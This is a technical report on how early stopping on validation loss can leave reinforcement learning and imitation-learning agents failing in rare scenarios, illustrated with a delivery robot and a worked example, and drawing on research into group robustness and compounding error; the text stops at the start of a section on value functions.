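# Early stopping on validation loss and rare-scenario failures in reinforcement learning agents

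## What early stopping, validation loss and reward each measure

Early stopping is a rule for when to stop training a machine learning model. An engineer sets aside part of the data and measures the model's error on it, called the validation loss, at regular intervals. Once the validation loss stops falling, the engineer ends training or goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model. The rule comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce known answers, such as the label of a picture or the next word of a text.

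Many models now steer robots and cars or carry out tasks on a computer. Several of the methods that train them also produce a validation loss, which developers may use for early stopping because it takes little compute to calculate. But this loss can level off while the agent still fails in situations that are rare in its data, because the loss is an average dominated by common situations. It also compares predictions with recordings, so it doesn't measure what happens once the agent's own actions begin to change its surroundings.

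### A delivery robot and a blocked doorway

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to desks in an office building. On about one trip in a thousand, a stack of boxes blocks its usual doorway, and the robot should turn round and take the other corridor.

The robot is the agent and the building is its environment. At each step the robot receives an observation (camera images, wheel readings), and its policy, a function that is now usually a neural network, turns that observation into an action. Training adjusts the network's parameters. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. One run from the mail room to the end of the trip is a rollout, also called an episode or trajectory. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the return of a rollout τ as its cumulative reward, R(τ) = r₀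 + r₁ + … + r_T. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)]. Some versions give less weight to later rewards, which makes little difference here.

Suppose the robot earns 1 if the parcel reaches the right desk within ten minutes and 0 otherwise. Each trip's return is then 1 or 0, and the average return over many trips is the success rate. *RACE* (2026), a proposal for ranking saved robot policies without running them, writes this rate as the probability that the robot reaches a successful state at some step t ≤ T, given starting conditions drawn from a distribution ρ₀. A success rate therefore always depends on which starting conditions the testers chose.

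A scenario is a type of situation, defined by its starting conditions and surroundings, such as "clear corridor" or "blocked doorway". The scenario distribution is how often each scenario occurs, and it can differ between the training data, the evaluation and deployment. In this report, a rare scenario is one that makes up little or none of the data or test runs used for evaluation, though it may be common once the robot is deployed.

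Training can take days, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. Deciding when to stop is nearly the same as deciding which checkpoint to deploy, since a team can train to the end of its budget and choose a checkpoint afterwards.

The team can score a checkpoint with open-loop or closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, it feeds the policy recorded observations and compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones, while the robot stays still. If the recording shows an operator steering the robot away from the boxes, the score measures how closely the policy's steering matches the operator's in each frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the robot, and each action determines what the camera shows next. The team then scores the checkpoint on whether the robot delivers the parcel.

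### Early stopping in supervised learning

Early stopping is meant to limit overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples beyond some point but gets worse on new ones. Morgan and Bourlard showed this at the end of the 1980s in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, where they trained networks to sort noisy points into 16 classes. After 5,000 iterations, their largest network classified 47.2% of the training points and 40.5% of the test points correctly. After 10,000, it classified 91.1% of the training points correctly but only 28.1% of the test points. In their speech recognition work, they were already halting training when the score on separate data stopped improving.

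Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist at Karlsruhe, turned this habit into an object of study in the 1990s. Most researchers, he wrote in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (1998), picked their stopping criterion ad hoc. The basic recipe, as Prechelt sets it out in *Early Stopping*, has four steps:

1. Split the training data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
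2. Train on the training set only, and measure the validation error every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

Real validation curves are too jagged for step 3. One of Prechelt's curves, from a glass classification task, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205. Stopping at epoch 400 instead of just after the early dip at epoch 45 would have taken about seven times as much training and improved validation error by 1.1%.

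Prechelt compared three families of stopping criteria that tolerate some rise in validation error. GL stops training when the validation error has risen more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far, calculated as GL(t) = 100 × (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1). PQ divides GL(t) by a measure of how much the training error is still changing, on the reasoning that a rise during rapid progress may reverse. UP stops training once the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch strips, regardless of the size of the rise. Prechelt tested 14 variants on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and 12 network shapes. The slow criteria gave about 4% lower test error than the fast ones but took about four times as long. No family had a large advantage over the others.

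The patience rule in current software resembles UP. In *EarlyStopping*, a function in the neural-network library Keras, the user chooses a quantity to monitor (the validation loss by default), the minimum change that counts as an improvement, and the patience, which is the number of epochs without improvement before training ends. The minimum change and the patience both default to zero, and the function keeps the last weights rather than the best ones unless the user asks otherwise. A team training the delivery robot might choose a patience of five epochs and a minimum change of 0.001. Learning to cope with the blocked doorway could easily lower the average error by less than that, so the rule would not count it as an improvement.

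Prechelt explains why early stopping works, in the cases where it does, by splitting the error into two parts. The first, approximation error, reflects how little the network has learned; it dominates early in training and shrinks with every epoch. The second grows as the weights become larger and more varied, which makes the network more sensitive to accidents of its training data. A good stopping point is where the second part starts to outweigh the first. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles followed a network with 800 hidden units through training and found that it came to resemble the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Stopping early amounts to picking a model of the right complexity from that sequence. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed that when the number of examples is very large, even the best possible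 stopping time improves generalization only slightly.

All of this assumes that the validation error resembles the error in use. Prechelt states this assumption explicitly and warns that a finite validation set is never perfectly representative. In a small example from his own results, the GL criteria did badly on the "building" problem, which included the study's only dataset split chronologically rather than at random. Caruana and colleagues recommend early stopping, but they also point out that overfitting can differ between regions of the input, while methods for controlling it often treat it as uniform. In their demonstration, a polynomial flexible enough to fit one stretch of a curve overfitted the neighbouring stretch, and no single level of flexibility suited both.

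### Where an agent has a validation loss

In behaviour cloning, the simplest case, a person drives the robot while software records the camera images and the person's actions, and the policy learns by supervised learning to copy those actions. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, describes such a policy as learning to predict what the demonstrator did next from the current sensor readings. Validation loss tests the policy on demonstrations kept out of training, but it may not measure error in the actions. Some current robot policies learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and Cowling notes that for these the loss measures the repair, not the action the robot finally carries out.

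Language-model agents go through a very similar stage, called supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning begins. The model learns to reproduce worked examples of a task, often written by a stronger "teacher" model. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a validation loss for this stage, the average negative log-likelihood per token (roughly, per word fragment) on teacher demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks. The researchers chose their checkpoints by task success in rollouts instead of by this loss.

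In offline reinforcement learning the agent again learns from a fixed set of recordings, but these include rewards, so the policy can in principle improve on the behaviour in them. Some of the recordings can be held out for early stopping, but Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, observe that standard algorithms rarely do this and instead perform a fixed number of updates and output the resulting policy. Checkpoints can also be ranked by estimated return, without new rollouts. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) did this with fitted Q-evaluation when training a navigation robot offline. For each checkpoint, it trained a separate network on the recordings to estimate the return that the policy would collect.

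Early stopping suits learned world models best, because these models are meant to predict and validation loss measures prediction error. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent then practises inside it. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual practice in MBPO, a well-known algorithm that uses world models, where training of each model ends when its loss on held-out data stops decreasing. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a significance test to decide what counts as an improvement, and a patience that grows with the logarithm of the number of state dimensions. But the loss gives little information about the policy that trains inside the model. If the robot has never met a blocked doorway, the recordings contain none, so the held-out error doesn't measure how well the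 model would predict one.

Online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by acting, has no fixed validation set. The agent generates its own training data, and the data change whenever the policy does. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes familiar tools such as train and test splits and cross-validation as "either different or non-existent" in the field. The code does usually contain a quantity named "loss", which misleads newcomers. For policy gradients, a standard family of training methods, OpenAI's *Extra Material* states that "the loss function means nothing" and advises watching only average return. The loss has the right gradient for a single update on fresh data, but its value does not approximate performance, and an optimiser can push it towards minus infinity on one batch while the policy collapses.

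An online run normally ends when it reaches a set number of environment steps. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) reviewed open-source libraries and found three ways of choosing which policy to output: the last one, the one with the best return during training, or the one with the best return in separate evaluation episodes. The choice matters because return can rise and fall repeatedly during a run. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide for the open-source library Stable-Baselines3, recommends a separate test environment and, for better performance, a larger training budget.

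### Two gaps between a flat loss and a reliable agent

Two different things can go wrong when a team stops on validation loss, and they call for different remedies.

The averaging gap arises because validation loss is a mean over all held-out examples, so a scenario with little weight in those examples barely moves it, whether or not the policy handles that scenario. There is also a loss–return gap, because a policy's error on recorded situations is a different quantity from the reward it collects when it acts. The two differ partly because small errors compound once the robot's own actions determine what it meets next, which can happen without a rare scenario. In an extreme case from *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a policy for a robot arm that moves chess pieces was trained on 100 simulated demonstrations. It reached its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates,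 when its success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and success had risen to 10%.

Selecting checkpoints by average reward instead of validation loss removes the mismatch between loss and return, but averaging can still hide failures in rare scenarios. For example, one checkpoint of the delivery robot might handle every blocked doorway but drop the parcel on two clear trips in a thousand, for a success rate of about 99.8%. Another might never drop a parcel but fail at every blocked doorway, for a success rate of 99.9%. The second would be chosen on average return. That choice is correct if all failures are equally bad and the test trips match those in the building, but not if a robot stuck in a doorway obstructs a fire exit.

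If the doorway is blocked on one trip in a thousand, a realistic number of test runs may not include a blocked doorway. Echevarrieta and colleagues got their best results with five evaluation episodes per check, which was adequate for the simulated control tasks they studied. Five trips by the delivery robot would include a blocked doorway only about 0.5% of the time. Even the 500 starting states they used as ground truth would include one only about 39% of the time.

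A team could also compute the validation loss separately for recordings of blocked doorways. This would reduce the problem of averaging rare cases with common ones, but the team still wouldn't know whether a low loss on those recordings means that the parcel arrives.

How much any repair helps also depends on where the scenario is rare. If blocked doorways are equally rare in deployment and in the validation data, say one in a thousand, the average loss accurately estimates the average error in use, though an average may not be what the operator cares about. If they are rare only in the validation data, the average loss is wrong as well as insensitive to them. This could happen if operators recorded their demonstrations at weekends, when nobody stacks boxes, but on working days boxes block one trip in twenty. Giving the few relevant recordings more weight can correct the average if somebody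 knows the true frequency, though an estimate from a handful of recordings will be noisy.

If the validation data contain no blocked doorway, the loss is the same whatever the policy would do there, and reweighting the data cannot help. Cowling found a failure of this kind on a real arm that picks up a ball. The most common failure in the study was an arm that never left its rest pose, which ended 96% of rollouts for one type of policy and 47% for another. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain that situation, because the demonstrator always moved. Every trial on the robot starts from rest, so the failure was common there and a few rollouts were enough to expose it. A few rollouts of the delivery robot would probably not include a blocked doorway unless someone put boxes in one.

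## Theory: how the average loss levels off before rare scenarios are learned

The averaging gap is a matter of arithmetic. Divide the held-out data into scenario types, and let p_k be the share of the data that belongs to type k and L_k the policy's average loss on that type. The validation loss is then a weighted sum:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K = Σ p_k L_k

If the policy goes from failing type k to handling it perfectly, and nothing else changes, the average loss L falls by p_k × L_k. If blocked doorways make up 0.1% of the data and have a loss of 1, the drop is 0.001. Average return is also a weighted sum over scenario types, so a policy can come close to the best possible average return while failing rare scenarios.

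This limit applies only to improvements, because many losses have no upper bound. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A policy that becomes confidently wrong about blocked doorways could reach a loss of 10 there and add 0.01 to the average. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples had extremely large losses. A large rise in loss on a rare scenario can therefore trigger early stopping, even though improvement on that scenario can do very little to postpone it.

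### A worked example with three scenarios

Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain clear corridors (95% of the data), people walking towards the robot (4.9%) and blocked doorways (0.1%). The loss on each type starts at 1 and decays as exp(−p_k t), where t is the number of epochs. The average is then

L(t) = 0.95 e^(−0.95t) + 0.049 e^(−0.049t) + 0.001 e^(−0.001t)

| Epoch | Loss, clear corridor | Loss, person ahead | Loss, blocked doorway | Average loss L | Fall in L over the next epoch |
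|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.048 | 0.0069 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.00088 |
| 65 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.937 | 0.0030 | 0.000098 |
| 693 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

A rule that ends training when an epoch lowers L by less than 0.0001 takes effect near epoch 65. By then L has fallen by 99.7% and its curve looks flat, but the loss on blocked doorways is still about 0.94. Halving that loss takes ln 2 / 0.001, or about 693 epochs, more than ten times the length of the stopped run.

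The gap is this large because a rare scenario has a small weight in the average and the policy also learns it slowly. Both effects scale with p_k, so learning the scenario lowers L by roughly p_k × p_k in the first epoch. For the blocked doorway, that is 0.000001, a hundredth of the threshold. In this model, a scenario rarer than about 1% can never by itself prevent early stopping at a threshold of 0.0001.

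Adjusting the stopping rule helps only a little. With a threshold of 0.000001, training would run to about epoch 194, and the doorway loss would still be 0.82. On a real validation curve, noise would hide a change that small. A patience of five epochs is also far too short, because from epoch 65 onwards the blocked doorway alone would need about 113 epochs to lower L by 0.0001.

Many rare scenarios can together lower the average loss enough to keep training going, even though a single one has too little effect to do so. Suppose half of the data are clear corridors and the other half consist of 500 different obstructions, each with a frequency of 0.1%. Together these obstructions lower L by about 0.0005 per epoch at first, so the same rule doesn't stop training until about epoch 1,600, when their loss has fallen to 0.2.

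The weighted sum also shows how the average loss changes if blocked doorways are more common in deployment than in the validation data. According to *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the effect of such a shift depends on how much the group proportions change, how much the losses differ between groups, and whether the high-loss groups become more common. If the team deploys the robot from epoch 65 somewhere that boxes block one trip in twenty, the average loss rises from 0.0030 to about 0.049, roughly sixteen times the value the team used when it decided to stop training.

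### Where the decay rates come from, and what they leave out

The exponential rates simplify a toy problem from *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Each class has its own parameter w_k and its own loss, ½w_k², and gradient descent minimises the average of these losses weighted by the class frequencies π_k. The gradient for w_k is proportional to π_k, so after t steps w_k is (1 − απ_k)^t times its starting value, where α is the step size. For a rare class, this is very nearly exponential decay at a rate proportional to the class's frequency. A larger step size would speed up the decay, but too large a step size makes the parameter for the most common class unstable.

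For a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy, the same researchers prove that the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t). This is slower than exponential decay, but a class ten times rarer still takes ten times as long to reach the same loss.

In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the timing more precisely for a classifier with K classes whose typical inputs are at right angles to one another. The model learns the classes from most to least frequent, reaching class i at a time of about (log K)/π_i, where π_i is the frequency of that class. With the frequencies from the worked example, their exact formula for noiseless data gives times of about 0.8, 16 and 795 for the probability of the correct answer to reach one half, where time is step size multiplied by number of steps.

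Their result also describes the shape of the average curve when class frequencies follow a power law, with the frequency of class i proportional to 1/i^α and α greater than 1. The loss stays near its starting value of log K until the model learns the most common class. It then falls as t^−(1−1/α), and finally as K/t once the model has learned nearly all the classes. With α = 2, the loss in the middle phase halves each time the training time quadruples. At that α, with the 2,048 classes in the researchers' simulations, the rarest class takes about four million times as long to learn as the most common one. The curve is smooth throughout the middle phase, so it has no step or bend where the model learns a particular rare class.

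The worked example and these theorems assume that the scenario types share little or nothing, but real networks reuse features. A robot that has learned to turn round at the end of a corridor already has part of what it needs at a blocked doorway, and would learn the rest faster than the formula suggests. Sharing can also interfere with learning the rare scenario, because thousands of trips through open doorways push the same weights towards driving straight on. Kunstner and colleagues observed such interference in a linear classifier, where the loss on rare classes initially rose.

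Sharing probably helps more when the right response to the rare case follows from the common ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial languages with a known grammar. For next-word prediction, it predicts that a model cannot deduce the rules that produce rare features from the frequent rules and needs more data to learn them. The worked example is most accurate for rare scenarios where the right response likewise cannot be deduced from common ones.

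### Evidence that networks learn frequent patterns first

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a standard text dataset and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, the loss on the most frequent words fell quickly while the loss on the rarest barely moved. The validation loss behaved similarly.

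To check that frequency was the cause, they altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks normally learn easily. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by stamping a small barcode on copies of the digits. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare half of the data. But when they made all the examples nearly orthogonal, so that learning one did not affect learning the others, gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast.

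The training algorithm strongly affects how quickly the policy learns rare scenarios. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the step for each parameter, which largely cancels the factor π_k in the gradient. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, it made progress on every frequency group. With this rescaling, the rare scenario in the worked example still has a tiny weight in the average loss, but the policy no longer learns it a thousand times more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) supports this with a simple model of word pairs, in which plain gradient descent performs poorly as the vocabulary grows if the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k.

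Adam doesn't entirely remove the difference between how well frequent and rare cases are learned. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Every algorithm soon reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did better still. Muon is a newer algorithm that equalises the size of the update across directions in a weight matrix.

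Wang and colleagues also tracked the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts in a one-layer model, where a fifth of the facts made up four-fifths of the data. This gap widened as the loss began to fall and narrowed only later. A team that stops such a run partway may well stop when the model's knowledge is most uneven.

Splitting the validation loss by group shows the order in which a model learns common and rare data. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) split the loss by data frequency and found that it fell for all frequencies at the very start, then mainly for frequent data, and later for medium-frequency and rare data. This kind of split requires knowing the groups in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead clustered examples whose losses changed together during training. In arithmetic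 and English text, they found abrupt improvements on particular groups of examples, even though the overall loss curve was smooth.

The loss can also level off before a model learns something new. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied models trained on invented biographies, measuring the loss on facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. The models quickly learned which answers were common overall, then plateaued for a long time before learning facts about individuals. During the plateau, they were developing the attention patterns that link a name to its facts. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave a new model finished attention patterns from an earlier run. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, so a patience setting that suits a small dataset could end training on a larger one just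 before the model learns facts about individuals.

In the same experiments, making some people appear more often in the training data shortened the plateau, apparently because the attention patterns learned from them also worked for everyone else. After the plateau, the least frequent people determined how long the remaining learning took. So the models learned a general mechanism early from common cases, but they still had to learn each rare fact from its own examples.

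None of these experiments involves an agent, but behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same kind of average with the same algorithms. The ordering should therefore carry over to the loss in those settings, though it may not carry over to what happens once the policy acts.

### When longer training does not help the rare group

The worked example suggests that the loss on blocked doorways will eventually fall with more training, assuming that progress on the training data carries over to new data. That assumption is weak for a scenario with few examples, and work on image and text classifiers shows that it can fail badly.

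In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied three datasets in which a clue gives the right answer for most examples but misleads on the rest. In Waterbirds, most water birds are photographed against water and most land birds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The researchers reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

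They compared ordinary training on the average loss with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst group's loss by shifting weight towards groups with high loss. They ran each method to convergence and for a small fixed number of epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Average loss, to convergence | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, to convergence | Group DRO, stopped early |
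|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 (97.3) | 6.7 (93.8) | 76.9 (97.4) | 86.0 (93.2) |
| CelebA | 41.1 (94.8) | 25.0 (94.6) | 41.1 (94.7) | 88.3 (91.8) |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 (82.5) | 66.0 (82.8) | 66.4 (82.0) | 77.7 (81.4) |

With ordinary training, the CelebA results fit the worked example well. Stopping early lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points and worst-group accuracy by 16 points. But training to convergence did not solve the problem, because the model fitted its rare training examples without learning what they had in common. It classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, but got more than half of the worst group's test images wrong.

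Under group DRO on CelebA, longer training lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% after the short run to 41.1% at convergence, while average accuracy rose by about three points. Once a network fits every training example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both close to zero, so it no longer matters which of them the training was meant to reduce. Stopping early or heavily penalising large weights keeps the network from fitting the training data this closely, so the emphasis on the worst group still has an effect.

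In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) questioned how much of this requires a special training method. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 79.7% in CelebA. It had reached 63.7% and 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' narrower search, which also used worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets for ordinary training and 14.9 points for group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

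They also restricted the choice to models trained without early stopping and with only a weak penalty on large weights. Ordinary training then scored 9.4 points lower and group DRO 10.3 points lower, though the test does not separate the effects of the two restrictions. A method that discards data until every group is as small as the smallest dropped only 1.5 points. On Waterbirds, it trained on 224 images and achieved the best result of any method, 89.1%.

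Reweighting can speed up the slow learning in the worked example, since a scenario with a larger weight has more effect on the parameters, but it can backfire over a long run. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes, either by showing the smaller class more often or by multiplying its loss, and trained to completion, which for CelebA meant about three times the usual number of steps. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments, and ended no better than without balancing. The researchers believe that the network overfitted the few minority examples it was repeatedly trained on. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop.

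Early stopping can therefore help a rare group if the monitored metric reflects that group, but choosing the metric is hard. Apicella and colleagues compared validation loss with macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, on 26 tabular datasets. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best macro-F1 reached anywhere in the run. For networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing among all the checkpoints of a finished run by macro-F1 kept this shortfall below 17.1% in 95% of runs, compared with 31.2% for validation loss. When the same metric also determined when to stop, with a patience of 20 epochs, macro-F1 did worse than validation loss, with 95% of runs below 43.4% and 33.5% respectively.

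One likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when a predicted class changes, so it can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still improving. The reversal did not appear for image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, where macro-F1 was a much better criterion in both roles. Still, the reversal is a reason to train for a fixed budget and choose a checkpoint afterwards, if the team has the resources.

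Worst-group accuracy is also limited because it depends on the few validation examples in one group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that when there were many groups, averaging accuracy over the three worst was a steadier way to choose a model and led to fairer results on most of its datasets. A good score on a group also doesn't guarantee good results on every version of that group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one existing method did slightly better than the paper's own on the standard Waterbirds test, but lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when the researchers changed which species made up the minority group.

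All of this assumes that somebody has labelled the groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out that even methods that train without group labels rely on them to choose the final model. *ProME* (2026) infers groups during training but uses true group labels in its validation set.

Suppose the delivery robot's team has 10,000 recorded trips for training, ten of which include a blocked doorway. Training from epoch 65 to epoch 693 shows the network those ten trips another 628 times. The network may learn to turn round when boxes block the way, or only to recognise those ten stacks of boxes, and the training loss would be similar in either case. A separate loss on held-out recordings of blocked doorways could distinguish the two. More epochs are useful only if the team also monitors a metric that reflects performance on the rare scenario,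 and even then ten examples may be too few to learn from.

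## Theory: why a lower loss need not mean a higher return

Computing a separate validation loss for blocked doorways would make poor predictions there less likely to be hidden by the average, but a lower loss on those cases still would not guarantee a higher return. How much loss and return can diverge depends on the kind of loss.

### Behaviour cloning: small errors compound

A cloned policy learns only from states the demonstrator visited. If the robot turns slightly late, it ends up at an angle to the wall. No demonstration starts from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

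Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Let an episode have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average probability of departing from the demonstrator's action in states that the demonstrator visits. If C(π) is the policy's expected total cost and C(π*) the demonstrator's, then

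C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy visits only states that the demonstrator would also have visited, so ε measures its error rate there. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Tε. After that, the demonstrations can't be used to predict what the policy will do, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this worst-case cost gives T²ε. Since the total cost can't exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the extra cost as at most roughly the smaller of T and T²ε.

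Suppose a delivery takes 1,000 steps and the robot has a 0.1% chance of error at each one. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A robot that recovers immediately spends an average of one step per trip off course, while a robot that never recovers spends about 368. On a 100-step trip, the robot that never recovers averages only about five steps off course, so making the trip ten times longer multiplies its time off course by about 75. The error rate on held-out demonstrations is 0.1% in all these cases.

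Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also prove a bound, uTε, that grows only linearly with T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Here, though, ε is the error in states that the policy itself visits, which held-out demonstrations don't measure. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects data from those states. The learned policy acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the policy then trains on everything collected so far.

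The quadratic bound can be too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the general bound as R × T × ε, up to a constant, where R is the largest possible return. This is quadratic only if the agent can earn reward at every step, so that R grows with T. The delivery robot earns at most 1 per trip, so its bound is linear in T. The paper also proves that the number of demonstrations needed need not grow with T if R is fixed, the policy is trained on cross-entropy (also called log loss), and the same network acts at every step and can represent the demonstrator. In its experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between the policy and its demonstrator.

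That result concerns how much data a team needs. It doesn't mean that a small loss per step is safe. With a log loss of 0.001 at every step, the probability of reproducing all 1,000 actions of a demonstration is e^(−1000 × 0.001), or about 37%. The loss summed over the episode is more informative than the per-step average that training logs usually show.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also relies on the policy matching the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time, which is possible for words or chess moves but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for continuous actions, the ratio of a policy's error in use to its error on the demonstrator's states can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This holds for smooth, deterministic policies even in systems where disturbances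 die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations are too alike for the learner to tell apart. Each demonstrator's control stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates closely is dangerous in one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

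This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid it, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. Another is action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, confirm that it reduces compounding error, and attribute part of its benefit to an effect similar to averaging several policies that react to observations of different ages. They calculate validation error to study how well each policy fits the data, and state that they do not use it as a proxy for task success.

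### Averaging over the steps of an episode

Validation loss can also rank two policies wrongly because it gives every step the same weight. For example, a robot might have to deliver a parcel on a trip of 100 steps. Policy A matches the demonstrator perfectly except at one step, where it steers 5 degrees off as the robot enters a narrow doorway. The robot hits the frame and the trip fails. Policy B steers 1 degree off at every step, alternating left and right, and delivers the parcel. Policy A has the lower loss because its single large error is averaged over all 100 steps.

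| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 25 / 100 = 0.25 | 100 / 100 = 1.0 |
| Largest single error | 5 | 1 |
| Outcome | Fails | Succeeds |

A team that selects on mean squared error would deploy policy A. Squaring penalises large errors more heavily, but A's single error would have to exceed 10 degrees before its mean squared error exceeded B's, or about 32 degrees on a trip of 1,000 steps. The doorway is a common scenario here, but the critical step is rare within the trip.

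*RACE* gives a similar example, in which one robot breaks a cup and the other arrives by a slightly different route. It identifies two faults in the average loss. The loss penalises deviations that the policy could have corrected, and it scores every later step as though the robot were still on the demonstrator's path, even though policy A would be stuck against the door frame. Action error also ignores how the surroundings respond to the robot. For this reason, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, expected that selecting hyperparameters by action error would give worse settings than comparing the states that the policy and demonstrator visit, and it did in their experiments.

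### Value learning: consistent but wrong

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that a policy will collect after taking action a in state s. True values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where r is the next reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error, which measures whether the estimates agree with one another. The value error, which is the difference between an estimate and the true value, is what matters, but a team can't usually calculate it because the true values are unknown.

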